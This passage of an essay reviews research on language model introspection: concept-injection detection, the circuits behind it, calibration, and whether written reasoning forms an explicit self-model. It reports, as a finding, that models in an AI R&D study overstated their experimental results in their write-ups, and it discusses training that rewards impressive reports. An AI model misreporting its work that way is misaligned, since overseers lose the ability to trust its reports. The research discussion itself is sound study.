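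Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect injections in particular or anything odd. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which a long prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything was about it. Nobody altered the model's activity directly. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials that had one and in 48.5% of gaslight trials. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

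| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used the gaslight prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model was almost as likely to blame the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports need only a general sensitivity to irregularity. Still, the model said "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the gaslight prompt, so its answers weren't random. Even this may overstate its ability, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths and reported the combination with the most accurate detection.

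*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. It counts a report as introspective if the report depends on an internal change, through an internal route, and isn't just a direct translation of that change into an answer. Singh and colleagues agree that a genuine monitor might not identify the source of a disturbance. A woman who feels dizzy knows something about her own state, even if she can't tell whether the cause is wine or an infection. What a model can do with the information matters more for the necessity claim. Knowing that its processing is unusual would be useful self-knowledge if the model could respond by slowing down or asking for help.

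### The circuit behind the reports

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Some parts of the network, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, each respond weakly to certain kinds of disturbance, and together they suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers held the main gates at their normal level of activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, as Lederman and Mahowald's results would suggest.

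Nobody trained the model to detect injections. Before its final stages of training, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a second model, whose developers had published every training stage, reliable detection first appeared with preference training, in which a model learns to favor one of two possible responses.

The usual tests may also understate what models can do. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A small trained adjustment to the network raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points and caused no false alarms. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when it was given a document arguing that AI introspection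 is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

The circuit is more elaborate than the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, and it is largely separate from the parts of the model that name the concept. But a threshold rule with many inputs could also produce a "yes" in response to a disturbance. Singh and colleagues say the evidence for second-order representation would be stronger if the detector responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, and if other parts of the model used its output, for example to express doubt. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It found that, after training, the parts of a model that detect artificial anomalies also help it report naturally arising signals.

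*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) compares the information inside a model with what the model can report. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its activity during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activity, to answer the same question. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion words and parts of words, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, which is chance. With the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. On an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

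So a disturbance leaves a trace without any learning, and training taught the model to use that trace. Early in training, the information was at most implicit, because only the researchers could read it. Later, the model could at least use it to answer a question. Rubin and colleagues warn that this trace is unusually easy to read, so a model that can report it may not have wider access to its own computation. When they disturbed a later layer instead of the earliest one, the base model was right only 37.7% of the time.

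### Knowing what one knows

Barr was interested in a more ordinary ability, knowing whether one knows something. Researchers often test this in models by measuring calibration. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right.

Binder and colleagues point out that a model can be well calibrated about the next word without being able to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Training on text directly encourages accurate probabilities for the next word. Like the image classifier's "cat, 82%", these probabilities can inform users even if the model never uses them. A model's prediction of whether it will answer correctly is closer to a feeling of knowing. Binder and colleagues review several studies in which models learned to make such predictions and could, to some extent, make them for new kinds of question. In a 2022 study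 of models at about the level of GPT-3, Kadavath and colleagues found mixed but generally positive evidence that a model predicts its own knowledge better than another model does.

Binder's models also learned something about their own uncertainty, although they had trained only on their most likely behavior. In one test, the average error in Llama's estimates of how often it would give each response fell from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. For a model that had trained on another model's behavior, the error fell only to 21.3.

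Recognizing ignorance may depend on something like familiarity. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and recognizing a name suppresses that default. It may therefore make something up when it recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one that he didn't write. The familiarity program for phone numbers made the same kind of mistake. A model that relied on this mechanism alone would be more likely to invent a phone number for Paul Newman than for a stranger.

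More recent models still misjudge their own work, or at least misreport it. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups.

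The exaggeration might be a failure of self-monitoring. But experimental results are facts about the world, so a model doesn't need introspection to describe them correctly. Training that rewarded impressive write-ups could also lead a model to exaggerate even if it tracked its own performance well. One way to tell would be to have the model bet on whether someone else could reproduce its result. If it bet cautiously after writing an exaggerated report, it probably had the self-knowledge but didn't use it in the report.

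### Whether written reasoning is an explicit meta level

Binder and colleagues, like Naphade and colleagues, had models predict their own behavior without writing out their reasoning. That restriction makes sense in a test of introspection, but it excludes the text in which current models most obviously discuss their own thinking. Models usually reason in writing before they answer a hard problem, and they often include remarks such as "let me check that step".

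If a model writes "that step may be wrong", the sentence is meta-level because it is about the model's own reasoning. The sentence is also explicit if it can affect what the model does next, because the model can read it, combine it with other information and later replace it with "the step was fine". The text serves much the same purpose as working memory in the proposal by Laird and colleagues.

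Software around the model can preserve such remarks for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model repeatedly and manages information between calls. A harness could store the note "my last three repairs failed the test" and show it to the model before the next repair.

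None of this is introspection by Lindsey's criteria, which exclude anything a model infers from its own output. But the necessity claim is about having an explicit self-model, however the system acquired it, and people also learn about themselves by reading their old diaries.

A remark like "let me check that step" might only be a habit the model learned from text in which people often write such things. Researchers can test this by changing "that step may be wrong" to "that step is fine" and seeing whether the model still goes back to the step. If it goes back in both cases, or in neither, the sentence has no influence.

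The written reasoning can also misdescribe what happens inside the network. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it had actually combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. A written check could still have caught a wrong answer, because checking the sum doesn't require knowing how the model produced it. The meta level in written reasoning can therefore be useful, but it mainly covers the steps the model writes down.

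### What capable models imply for the necessity claim

Capable language models may show that explicit self-models are unnecessary for intelligence, because they can do work that very few people can even though their introspection is unreliable and a strange prompt can mislead it. But the experiments that show weak introspection mostly test access to hidden internal states. A model without that access could still use explicit facts about its abilities, or remarks in its written reasoning. The argument against explicit self-models therefore requires evidence that these models would be as capable without such self-knowledge, and nobody has shown that yet.

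Alternatively, training may have produced self-models unintentionally. The best evidence is the circuit that Macar and colleagues found and OLMo's ability, acquired from ordinary training on text, to locate a disturbance. But these abilities are narrow. They concern artificial disturbances that a model never encounters in normal use, so they could be by-products of a general mechanism for detecting anomalies. Even if they amount to a crude self-model, the language model may not need it for anything.

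A defender of the necessity claim could say instead that weak self-knowledge explains why models still fail. An agent that overestimates its own results will stop too early, and one that can't tell that its approach isn't working will keep repeating it. This is plausible for long projects, but an agent may also fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge or loses track of earlier work. Improving one kind of self-knowledge also doesn't necessarily improve others. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, but this didn't consistently improve the models' scores on most other tests of self-knowledge or their ability to coordinate with copies of themselves. The study didn't test whether the training made models better at long projects.

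These explanations can each be partly true. Training might have produced enough self-knowledge for problems where mistakes are visible in the written work, but too little for a month-long project in which the model has to judge its own limits.

To find out, researchers could locate the parts of a model that carry information about itself, disable them, and give the model a wide range of tasks. They would also need to disable other parts of the same size for comparison, since any damage could make a model worse. If only the model's reports about itself got worse, the self-model wasn't contributing to its intelligence. If the model also failed at unfamiliar tasks but not at routine ones, that would suggest that training had produced a self-model it relied on.

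Researchers could also improve a model's self-knowledge and see whether its other work improves. The adjustment that Macar and colleagues trained is a possible starting point, though detecting injections may have little to do with judging one's own work. A better experiment would train one model to predict its own errors and give another the same amount of extra practice at the tasks. If the first model then completed more freelance projects than the second, poor self-knowledge had probably been limiting its performance.

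A third experiment would delete each remark the model makes about its own reasoning as it writes, and leave the steps about the problem. If the model still solved just as many hard problems, the remarks were probably only a habit. If it solved far fewer, the remarks were helping it solve them.

Such experiments could refute the necessity claim more easily than they could prove it. The claim would be false if even one generally intelligent model did just as well after losing all its explicit self-knowledge. If every model we tested got much worse, we would know that these models depend on explicit self-knowledge, but a machine of a different design might not.
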